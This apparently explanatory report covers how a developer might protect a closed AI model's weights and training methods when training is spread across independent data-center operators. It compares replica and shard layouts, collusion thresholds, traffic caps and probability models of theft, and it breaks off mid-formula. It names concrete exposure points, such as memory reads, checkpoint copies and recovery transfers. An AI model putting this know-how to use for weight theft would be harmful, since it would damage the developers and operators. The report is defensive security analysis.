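# Training a closed AI model across several vetted data-center operators

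## What a consortium of vetted operators is and what it must protect

The developer of an AI model is the organisation that owns it and directs its training. Training a large model takes more computing power than most developers own, so they rent it. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret. An operator is an independent company or public body that runs a data center where part of the training takes place. A consortium is a group of operators, each of which the developer has identified and approved before it joins a training run.

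Ordinary training puts the weights in readable form on machines the operators control. Technology exists to hide the weights from operators, but not every operator has it and not every training run can use it. Without it, a developer has to rely on contracts, audits, personnel vetting and the choice of legal jurisdiction. Whether those are enough depends largely on who is trying to take the weights.

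The standard work on that subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By contrast, RAND estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

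### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

A developer may rent from several operators and give each a different job. For example, one data center trains the new model, another handles customers' queries, and a third runs small experiments. These rentals are separate, and the operators don't need to work with one another.

A consortium is the group of operators behind a shared run, which is a single training job spread across machines in several operators' buildings. The machines exchange results continuously, as if they were one computer, so every operator handles all or part of the current weights.

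Under joint ownership, the operators pay for the model together and each has a right to the weights. Hiding the weights from an operator therefore makes little sense, and the contracts deal mostly with who may use or sell the model.

The confusion matters because people take evidence for one arrangement as evidence for another. A developer that rents data centers from five operators has not shown that it can train one model across all five. A training run across five buildings of a single company doesn't test trust between firms. Volunteer networks on the internet are no precedent either, because a developer that publishes its weights has no secret for an operator to steal. Seventy contributors trained one such volunteer model, Covenant-72B, according to 0G Labs (2026). 0G Labs is a rival company that is retraining a 107-billion-parameter model of its own and promises to publish all the weights.

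### Why the weights lie open during training

Training begins when the machines load the weights into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The chips process a batch of data, change the weights slightly to fit it better and send the change to the other chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* puts the number of such updates in the billions. Ordinary arithmetic doesn't work on encrypted numbers, so the weights stay unencrypted in memory throughout training.

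No single chip can hold a very large model. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* describes a typical set-up in which software splits the layers of the network across the chips of one rack, up to 72 of them, and repeats the whole model on other racks, each with different data. A full copy of the model at one site is called a replica, and a part that is useless without the others is called a shard. Any chip in the rack can read and write its neighbours' memory directly, as NVIDIA explains in an account of its GB300 machines, and the rack is designed this way for speed.

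Chips also fail, so the software regularly saves the state of the run to storage as a checkpoint, a set of files that someone can copy. In its first phase, Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*. After each one, the job had to go back to the last good checkpoint. Meta has since cut the figure to about 11, but developers would still need checkpoints at that rate.

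An administrator who controls the machine can therefore get the weights either by attaching a debugging tool to the training program and reading its memory or by copying the checkpoint. The usual encryption prevents neither. Disk encryption protects data if someone steals a disk, and link encryption protects it if someone taps a cable. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) mentions using MACsec, a form of link encryption, on the long connections between parts of its network. But the machine needs the key to decrypt the data before it can compute, so an administrator who controls the machine can read the data too.

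A model's size protects it from theft less than one might hope. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. RAND argues that the terabytes of storage frontier models need help defenders, because a large transfer is easier to notice, but in a rented data center the operator keeps many of the logs that would show the transfer.

### What cryptographic protection would change

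Cryptographic protection means keeping the weights unreadable to the operator while the operator's machines compute on them. The form closest to practical use is confidential computing, in which processors isolate or encrypt data in use so that the machine's administrator can't access it. Confidential computing depends on attestation, a signed report from a chip that identifies the running hardware and software.

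The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. The chip reports what software it is running and signs the report with a secret that the manufacturer built in. If the report matches the software the developer expects, the developer releases the key to the protected part of the processor. The administrator can still switch the machine off but can't read anything useful in its memory. The developer now has to trust the chipmaker and its own code rather than the operator's staff, and that trust has limits too.

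In mid-2024 RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, but judged it not yet ready for production. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reported in June 2026 that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform now has confidential computing built in to protect models and data while AI agents are running. This claim covers running finished models, not training new ones.

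Computing on encrypted data would remove the need for a trusted chip. The best-known method is homomorphic encryption. Developers do not train large models this way because each operation takes orders of magnitude more computation than the same operation on unencrypted data.

### The assets, and RAND's scale of attackers

Most of the literature is about theft of the weights, but a consortium also puts the developer's training methods at risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats methods as an asset in their own right. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. A method can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, without a large data transfer that someone might notice. Operators' technicians who help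 to repair a failing run may well see settings, error messages and fragments of code. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

The developer also needs the run to have integrity, meaning that the machines do the work as ordered and nobody alters the data, the updates or the result. SecurityWeek points out that tampered weights can make a model's output wrong or even dangerous. RAND expressly left integrity out of its study, so a site could reach a high RAND level for protection against theft without guaranteeing that it ran the job honestly.

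RAND's scale is the common measure of security against theft. It sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection that would probably defeat operations in the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who RAND has in mind | Measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
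| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Access control, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a modest effort | Weights on servers only, managed encryption keys, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Leading criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Insider-threat program, narrow software interfaces to the weights, two independent security layers |
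| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The few operations that the strongest states put first | Complete network isolation, eight independent layers |

RAND built the scale from written sources and interviews with 32 experts, who agreed less about its higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

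RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and one is to find an additional, less secure copy. An operator with weak security therefore puts the weights at risk if it holds a full replica, however secure the other operators are. RAND's benchmarks first call for confidential computing at SL4, so a consortium without it falls short of SL4 as RAND wrote it, whatever its contracts provide. RAND did attach the words "when available" to this requirement, and it offered the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, not as a complete standard. Even so, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that institutional measures alone can keep out an intelligence agency.

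### Five adversaries

RAND's classes rank attacks by capability. For a consortium, the attacker's relationship to the operator matters at least as much, and it distinguishes five kinds of attacker.

- Outside criminals break in over the network or through a supplier, in order to sell the model or extort money. They belong in OC2 or OC3.
- A bribed or aggrieved employee already has a badge or a login. This is the plainest case of an insider: a person with authorised access to the premises, machines or accounts, whoever employs them. The operator's technicians count, and so do its contractors and the developer's own engineers. RAND puts insiders in OC3 and warns that SL2 does not cover them.
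- The operator may act as a firm. Its management decides to copy the weights or study the methods, and its staff carry out the decision as part of their jobs. Some large operators train models of their own and would have a use for a rival's.
- A government with legal power over the operator can order it to hand over data or give access, possibly in secret.
- A foreign intelligence service has no such power, so it recruits insiders by bribery or extortion, or gets its own candidate hired. Its operations fall in OC4 or, if the target matters enough, OC5.

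The scale fits the criminals, the employee and the foreign service reasonably well, but it fits the operator and its government badly because neither needs much skill. The operator already controls the machines, and its government has the power to command that control. The operator itself would also maintain most of the barriers in RAND's benchmarks. RAND includes vendors with access to information among its routes of attack, and warns that organisations will find protection significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

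### How far practice has come by late 2026

AI developers commonly rent computing capacity from several operators under separate contracts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best-documented case. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon, 5 gigawatts with Google and Broadcom, $30 billion of capacity in Microsoft's Azure cloud, a $50 billion investment with the data-center company Fluidstack, and all of SpaceX's Colossus 1. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a rough total. These figures do not separate training from serving customers, and they give no evidence that any single training run spans more than one operator.

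Some training runs have also spanned several sites, but within one company. Google said it trained its first Gemini model "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to notes on the technique by Lockwood, who writes on supercomputing. Each group of 4,096 chips held a replica of the model. Lockwood also reports that OpenAI has confirmed training GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, but those clusters may have been at the same site.

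The boldest claim comes from Microsoft, which links its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. "It's a network of sites supporting that one job," a Microsoft manager says in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) makes a weaker claim, describing a network that assigns different kinds of work to the sites to keep the chips busy. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that Microsoft finished its first Wisconsin data center only in June 2026, seven months after announcing the link. TechInformed reports that OpenAI uses the network alongside Microsoft's own AI teams, so two developers share it, but Microsoft is the only operator.

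Meta comes closest to a mixed case. Meta (2025) describes its Prometheus supercomputer as occupying several of its own buildings, some weatherproof tents and adjacent colocation facilities. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026) reports that Meta trained its Muse Wonder model there. In a colocation facility, another company provides the building, power and cooling, and the customer brings the machines. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists Meta as both owner and user of the chips. So an outside firm may control physical access to some of the machines, which matters for theft, but it does not administer them.

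Joining the machines of independent firms would be a larger step, and part of the difficulty is technical. Chips in a normal training run synchronise several times a second, and light in optical fiber takes at least about 6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles. Companies handle this with dedicated cables, but in November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* still described high-performance links between regions as "(almost) here". Other methods reduce the need for such links. With DiLoCo, for instance, each site trains on its own for a while before the sites merge their results. 0G Labs says it used a method from the same family to train its 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. The figure comes from a press release and deserves some caution, but if it is even roughly right, cabling will not stop independent operators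 from training a model together. Researchers told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power for a frontier model, so the pool of candidates is small in any case.

There is no publicly known case of independent operators jointly training a closed frontier model, whether in a shared run for one developer or as joint owners of the model. An unannounced case could exist, since developers seldom disclose which buildings a run used.

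## Deciding what each operator will hold

Before choosing operators, the developer has to decide how to divide the model among them. That decision sets the collusion threshold, the smallest number of operators that a thief must compromise, or that must cooperate, to obtain the whole model. With four operators, the developer can set it anywhere from one to four. A higher threshold usually increases network traffic or makes the run less able to survive a failed site.

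*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sorts decentralised training into two families. One gives every site a full replica and synchronises the replicas less often or with less traffic. The other splits the model across sites. Developers can combine the two, and with either they can keep the checkpoints and the merging of updates at their own home site.

If four operators train the trillion-weight model from the earlier example, they must store optimizer data as well as its 2 TB of weights. The optimizer is the part of the software that decides how to change each weight. AdamW, a common choice, stores a more precise master copy of each weight and two running averages of its past corrections. At 4 bytes each, these three values add 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB in total. A checkpoint that can resume training therefore takes up about 14 TB, but a thief needs only the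 2 TB of weights to run the model.

### A full replica at every site

In the DiLoCo family, all sites start from the same weights. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H, on its own portion of the data, and then reports how far its weights have moved. The merge averages these movements over the M sites:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right)$$

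Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the shared starting weights and $\theta_m$ for the weights at site m after its H steps. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights, the sites load the result, and the next round begins. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), this reduces the number of synchronisations by roughly a factor of H but makes the merge somewhat worse.

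Google's latest version removes the waiting as well. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises them in turn, one per step. A central program merges whatever has arrived and leaves out late sites. In simulations of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training, according to Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

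Replicas also tolerate failures well. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. With the chips in four independent groups, the cluster spent 82% of its time on useful work, against 58% for a conventional run that can continue with fewer chips. (The announcement's 27% figure for conventional training is for a run that can't continue with fewer chips.) Model quality was about the same in tests of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The example model is over a hundred times larger, so this result may not apply to it, although the team found that its method compared better with conventional training as models grew.

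Giving each operator a full copy of the model is the worst choice for secrecy. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026) describes each worker in this kind of training as holding a copy of the model. The copies drift apart slightly between merges, but each is a working model, so the collusion threshold is one operator. Adding an operator adds computing power and resilience, but also another place from which a thief can steal the whole model.

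### Consecutive layers at each site

A pipeline divides the model by layers. The first operator holds the first block of layers, the second holds the next block, and so on. Each site sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. After the last layer, the software compares the model's prediction with the real text and sends corrections back along the same route. Each operator's weights and optimizer state can stay at its own site. In the example, each operator holds 500 GB of weights and 3 TB of optimizer state, so a thief who compromises one operator gets a quarter of the model, which won't run by itself.

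Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report a run of this kind by Pluralis Research, which works on training over the internet. Over 40 days, 330 volunteer machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven stages, with each machine holding one stage. Uncompressed activations would have overloaded home internet connections, so the software compressed them about 100-fold. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data-center baseline. Professional operators with steadier machines and faster links should lose less throughput.

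Pipeline traffic grows with the amount of text the model processes. Suppose the activations for one token are 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, and the run processes 2 million tokens a second, or roughly 15 trillion in three months. Each boundary between operators then carries about 65 gigabytes (over 500 gigabits) a second in each direction. If Pluralis's compression worked equally well at this scale, about 5 gigabits a second would be enough. That is very uncertain, because the largest model in the Pluralis run was less than a hundredth the size of this one.

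A pipeline with one operator per stage is also fragile, because an outage at any operator stops all the others. The Pluralis run survived 607 departures because several machines held each stage.

Sharding protects the developer's methods less than it protects the weights. Most layers of a language model repeat one design, so an operator that sees a quarter of them can work out much of the architecture. The operator that runs the first layers may also see the training text.

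### A home site that merges and stores

Both systems already contain something like a home site. Google's central program holds the current shared weights, and its arithmetic is simple enough for ordinary processors, so even a developer without accelerators could host it. In the Pluralis run, only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights, because a volunteer who dropped out halfway would have spoiled part of the result. Those machines also saved the checkpoints.

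A home site doesn't hide the weights from the machines that compute with them. If four operators hold replicas, the threshold stays at one wherever the merging happens. With a home site, though, the operators no longer need to store checkpoints or send the model to one another.

In Google's design, a site that has been down for too long copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy peer. This is harmless within one company, but in a consortium it is an approved way to move 14 TB of model data from one firm to another, and anyone who can pose as a returning site can use it. If the home site handles recoveries, operators with replicas never need a direct connection to each other.

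The drawback is that everyone's traffic must pass through a hub. An attacker who broke into the hub could get the whole model, though the developer guards the hub itself. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights of their model. But Pluralis's machines save the stages to cloud storage for newcomers to download, so whoever controls that storage could presumably assemble the full model.

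In a stricter design, the developer would keep a few layers at its home site and compute them on its own accelerators. The operators would then lack part of the model even if they combined everything they held. The developer would need enough accelerators to keep up with the rest of the training run, and every batch of text would have to pass through the home site.

### Trading resilience for a higher threshold

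Keeping each shard at more than one operator protects the run against outages but lowers the threshold. Suppose r of the n operators hold each shard. Any n − r + 1 operators then have the whole model between them, because the remaining r − 1 are too few to hold every copy of a shard. The threshold therefore cannot exceed n − r + 1. To survive the loss of any one site without fetching a backup, r must be at least 2, so the best possible threshold for four operators falls from four to three.

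| Layout for four operators | Weights at each site | Operators needed for the whole model | If one site fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four replicas | 2 TB | 1 | The others continue |
| Two pipelines, each with two half-model shards | 1 TB | 2 | One pipeline continues |
| Six shards, one for each pair of operators | 1 TB | 3 | The others hold every shard |
| Four shards | 500 GB | 4 | The run stops |
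| Four shards, with a few layers at home | Just under 500 GB | All four still lack the home layers | The run stops |

The second and third layouts put the same amount of data at each site, but the third has a higher threshold. Its weakness is that any two operators together hold five of the six shards. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief with a large part of a model can freeze that part and train the rest. Nobody knows what it would cost to train a missing sixth of a frontier model this way, but it should cost far less than starting over. Keeping back only a few layers at a home site may be weak protection for the same reason.

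A developer can often get enough resilience from backups. It keeps one live copy of each shard and an in-house checkpoint, and when an operator fails, a substitute loads the missing shard. Sending 3.5 TB of weights and optimizer state over a 10-gigabit link takes about 47 minutes. If the consortium has spare machines and can tolerate such pauses, four shards with in-house backups look better than any layout with duplicate shards, at least for secrecy. All these thresholds assume that the operators fail independently, but shared software can easily make them fail together.

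### Why a cap on outgoing traffic loses its force

One standard defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building. This works well for large models because their weights are enormous and their answers are small. With a cap of one megabyte per second, stealing 2 TB of weights would take 23 days, giving the guards that long to notice.

Such a cap, built into hardware, is a central part of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level. The standard states that the cap depends on the model being substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and it requires other controls where this is not the case.

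This assumption fails when training runs across several sites. With Google's schedule of one fragment per step, the example model sends about 83 GB out of each site at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 67 gigabits per second, and traffic equal to the full 2 TB leaves every four minutes. A cap that permits this is over 8,000 times looser than the one above. Google's real run had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 GB at 2 bytes per weight, and a link of 2 to 5 gigabits per second can send that much in 38 to 96 seconds.

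Sending less data helps only a little. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports 27% fewer synchronisations than DiLoCo with no loss of training performance, which would stretch the four minutes to five and a half. The Google team found that compressing the exchanged updates from 16 bits per number to 4 had almost no effect on a small model, but compressing them to 2 bits raised its error by 32%. At 4 bits a full exchange is still 500 GB, and a thief can compress stolen weights too. Pipelines don't solve the problem either, because even with Pluralis's compression, the traffic at one boundary would equal a 500 GB shard in about 13 minutes.

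The developer can still restrict where the traffic goes. If a site's only outside connection runs to the home site, an intruder can't send the weights directly to a server abroad, and a theft that displaced normal updates would disrupt the training run. This is a useful obstacle to a criminal on the network but a weak one to the operator, which owns the building and can attach another cable or carry out a drive.

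### Making stolen shards go out of date

Sharding's protection can weaken over time, because a thief might copy one operator's shard in March and another's in June, or an operator might leave the consortium and keep its shard. The danger is greater in open networks, where one participant can keep rejoining under new names until it has held every stage. Long and colleagues propose a scheme called Unextractable Protocol Models, which makes shards from different dates incompatible.

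Two numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose one shard contains a 3, the next contains a 4, and the model uses only their product, 12. Multiplying the first number by 2 and dividing the second by 2 gives 6 and 2. Doing the same to those numbers with 5 gives 30 and 0.4. The product is 12 both times, but a thief who took the 6 from the first round and the 0.4 from the second would get a product of 2.4.

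In a real model, the numbers are matrices. Let V be the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. At each round t, the software draws a random invertible matrix $T_t$ and replaces

$$V \leftarrow V T_t, \qquad U \leftarrow T_t^{-1} U.$$

Since $V T_t T_t^{-1} U = VU$, the model as a whole computes exactly what it did before. Both stages then delete $T_t$. A thief who holds V from round s and U from a later round t needs the missing product

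$$B = T_{s+1}T_{s+2}\cdots T_t$$

to make them fit, because only $V_s B U_t$ gives back the original VU. A participant at the boundary knows the latest transform, so it could bridge two neighbouring rounds. To prevent that, the scheme makes newcomers wait two rounds before they join. In transformers, the standard architecture for language models, some weights in every layer depend on the transforms at both ends of the stage, so the thief can't fix one boundary at a time.

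Long and colleagues tested this on small models. They applied 10,000 transforms to finished versions of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). At ordinary 32-bit precision, this changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.01. They also trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, using random rotations and reflections as the transforms. The final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without transforms.

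The overhead was small in simulations on one machine, though it may differ between real sites. During training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time and under 1% to memory use. When the finished model was running, a transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to response times, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. The scheme also can't use the AdamW optimizer, because one of AdamW's running averages loses the plus and minus signs needed to transform it. Long and colleagues used Muon instead. The Pluralis run used AdamW, so it wasn't a field test of the scheme.

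Long and colleagues tested how useful mismatched shards would be to an attacker by stitching together layers of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from different rounds. At first the result predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Training it further to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17, a better score, took about 80%. Long and colleagues consider even 10% out of reach for most attackers in a volunteer network. But a rival developer or a state that can afford a training run anyway would save roughly 20 to 40% of the computation. These estimates come from one small model, and a better attack could require less computation.

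### When one operator supplies a quarter of the machines

Long and colleagues designed their analysis for a network of thousands of strangers. They assume that most participants are honest, any attacker controls a tiny fraction p of the machines, and the network assigns machines to stages at random. With S stages and R copies of each, they estimate the chance of a successful theft over T rounds as $(T-2)(3pR)^S$, which stays small as long as 3pR is below about 0.2. In a consortium of four equal operators, each controls a quarter of the machines, so p is 0.25. Even with a single copy of each stage, 3pR is 0.75, nearly four times the suggested limit.

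The consortium can avoid that problem by giving each operator a fixed stage, so that no operator ever holds any other stage, however long the run lasts. But the transforms then protect against much less, since they were meant for attackers who join and leave.

A permanent member never loses access, so it can save a copy of its shard after every transform, and one of those copies will match whatever someone steals from a neighbour. It can also keep a log of the transforms it should have deleted. The operators on both sides of a boundary know the transform there, so in a line of four operators, the two in the middle together know the transforms at all three boundaries. If both kept logs, they could align shards stolen from the other two on different dates. The scheme therefore depends on the operators deleting the transforms from machines that they themselves control.

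The transforms offer no protection if a thief, or the operators together, can reach every stage at the same moment, because the shards must fit together at that moment for training to work. Unextractable Protocol Models therefore keep the collusion threshold from falling below four as operators leave and break-ins accumulate over a long run, but they don't raise it. That seems worth 1.6% more training time, provided the developer can accept the change of optimizer.

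### The single-facility rule in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) is stricter about training across several data centers. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers and data-center companies. The draft requires every system with direct access to the most sensitive models to be inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a single physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for the traffic cap must go on encrypted physical media.

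The rule would apply even if one company owned all the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues admit that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible" under the rule, or may need very different methods. Their one example of such a method, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on storage devices carried between them.

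Under this rule, a pipeline can't work by courier, because every batch of text has to cross every boundary within seconds. Replicas could work in principle, with or without a home site to merge them. But at ten seconds a step, a daily exchange means 8,640 steps between merges, 360 times the interval in Google's experiments. Every site would also still hold a full copy of the model, so the slower schedule wouldn't improve secrecy.

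The draft is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues list the rule among their open questions. They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading intelligence service, even with several encryption devices in series, and they ask for evidence either way. The rule is meant to defend against the strongest attackers on RAND's scale, so a developer worried mainly about criminals and dishonest employees can reasonably accept the risk of connected sites. Under the current draft, a developer that wants SL5 would have to train at a single facility and give other operators only work that doesn't touch the weights.

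## Calculating how the risk grows with each added operator

A short probability calculation is enough to compare the risk in a consortium of two operators with the risk in a consortium of eight, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody has published how often data-center operators lose model weights, so the values of p, c and the other quantities in these calculations are illustrative. The comparisons between designs are more reliable than any single figure.

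### One replica per operator

Suppose each operator holds a full replica and has a yearly chance p of losing it, whether to a hacker, a burglar or one of its own staff. If losses at different operators are independent, all n operators keep the model safe for a year with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With p at 2%, the risk is 2% for one operator, 7.8% for four and 14.9% for eight. Each new operator adds slightly less than 2 percentage points, because in some years the model would have leaked through another operator anyway. For small p, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of operators.

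The risk grows with time in the same way. Four operators that each hold the model for three months and then delete it together carry the same 2% risk as one operator that holds it for a year. Prompt deletion is therefore very useful, if the developer can be sure it happens.

Real operators differ in risk, so the chance of a loss is one minus the product of their separate chances of keeping the model safe. Three operators with a 1% risk each give a combined risk of 3.0%, and adding a fourth with a 5% risk raises it to 7.8%. A developer that admits its best candidates first will often have to decide whether to accept a similar increase, since later candidates tend to be weaker.

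The value of p also depends on the attacker. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that a guard force may be highly effective against three attackers and grossly insufficient against ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify the attack that a site must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. A developer similarly needs a separate p for each type of attacker. If 2% is a reasonable guess for criminals at a well-run site, the figure for a foreign intelligence service might be 30%. With four replicas, the probability of at least one leak within a year would then be 76%.

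### Failures that reach every operator at once

The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume failures are independent. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, describe a common belief among program managers that a spare component halves the chance of failure. That is true only if the two components fail independently, which they rarely do, although the spare usually helps somewhat.

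Operators in a shared run have a lot in common. They run the same training software, which the developer sends to all of them, and probably the same make of chip with the same firmware. They may use the same maintenance contractor or answer to the same government. A common-cause failure is one event that compromises several operators at once, and any of these could produce one. If c is the yearly chance of an event that exposes all the operators, the formula becomes

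$$1-(1-c)(1-p)^n.$$

A c of 1% raises the risk from 7.8% to 8.7% for four replicas, and from 14.9% to 15.8% for eight. The common cause matters little for replicas because one ordinary break-in is enough to lose the model, and there are already many chances for one.

The Cloud Hopper intrusions are a well-documented example of a common cause. From about 2014, the hacking group APT10 broke into managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems remotely. It then used the providers' administrator access to enter their clients' networks. PwC and BAE Systems described the campaign in a 2017 report. In December 2018, the US Department of Justice charged two members of the group, alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and counted victims in at least 12 countries.

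Four operators with good security would have the same exposure if one such provider administered all their machines. Cloud Hopper can't be used to estimate c, though, because the public record doesn't show how many providers the group attacked without success.

### What sharding gains, and where the gain stops

With shards, a thief has to succeed at several operators. If any k of the n operators hold the whole model between them, the chance that independent losses reach that threshold within a year is

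$$q=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j},$$

and the total risk, with the common cause included, is $1-(1-c)(1-q)$. For four operators:

| Operators a thief needs | p = 2%, independent | p = 2%, plus c = 1% | p = 30%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one (replicas) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 76% |
| Any two | 0.23% | 1.2% | 35% |
| Any three | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| All four | 0.00002% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

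The second row slightly overstates the risk for a consortium with two pipelines, each split into halves. Only four of the six possible pairs of operators hold both halves, so the independent risk is 0.16%.

Without a common cause, sharding appears to reduce the risk greatly. Once c is 1%, no threshold can bring the risk below 1%, and nearly all the benefit comes from moving from replicas to a threshold of two. Raising the threshold from two to four lowers the risk by only about another 0.2 percentage points. In that case, a developer should probably spend any additional money on the software and contractors that the operators share. A home site that stores complete checkpoints has the same effect as c.

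A strong attacker's successes are the least independent, so it would be a mistake to rely on the last column, where high thresholds seem to help much more against such an attacker. An intelligence service that has broken into three operators will know the software and have every reason to persist with the fourth.

Dividing control among people has the same weakness. The vault of Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 one gang met that requirement in a single operation by kidnapping the families of two managers, and stole £26 million (Bunn and Sagan, 2014, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*).

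### Losses that add up over several years

The table covers a single year. If stolen shards stay usable, a thief can collect them one at a time. Over five years, an operator with a yearly p of 2% has a 9.6% chance of losing its shard. The chance that all four operators lose theirs is 0.0085%, about a hundred times the chance if all four losses had to fall in the same year. If any two shards are enough, the five-year risk is 4.9%, compared with 1.2% if both losses have to fall in the same year.

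Long and colleagues find the same pattern in volunteer networks. Without their transforms, an attacker's chance of having held all S stages after T rounds is roughly $(pRT)^S$, where p is now the attacker's share of the machines and R is the number of copies of each stage. With seven stages, doubling the length of the run multiplies the chance by 128 while the chance is still small. With the transforms, the chance grows only in proportion to time.

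Old shards become less useful during training because the weights keep changing. This protection ends when training does, so an operator that keeps its shard of the finished weights remains a risk for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### Break-ins that spread from one operator to the next

A common cause can also start inside one of the operators. An attacker who breaks into one may be able to reach the others through a network link or an administrator's account that works at several sites. Each added operator then provides another place for such an attack to start.

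Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, used the example of an airliner to warn about adding guards at nuclear sites. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. Boeing made a calculation of this kind for its 777 and settled on two engines. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example.

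The same reasoning applies to a model that a thief can use only with all n shards. If a fraction f of break-ins spread to every other operator, the yearly risk is

$$1-(1-fp)^n+\big((1-f)p\big)^n.$$

The first two terms give the chance of at least one break-in that spreads, and the last gives the chance that every operator suffers a break-in but none spreads. With p at 2% and Sagan's figure of 40% for the share of break-ins that spread, the risk is 2.0% for one operator, 1.6% for two, 2.4% for three and 3.2% for four. Splitting the model into four shards would then be riskier than giving the whole model to one operator. If only 10% of break-ins spread, the risk is 0.4% for two operators and 0.8% for four, and it doesn't exceed the single operator's 2% until there are eleven operators.

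So under this model two operators are the best number in both cases, and a developer that needs more should look closely at f. The layout of the network probably has a large effect on it. If every operator connects only to a hub, n operators need n links. If each connects directly to all the others, they need

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

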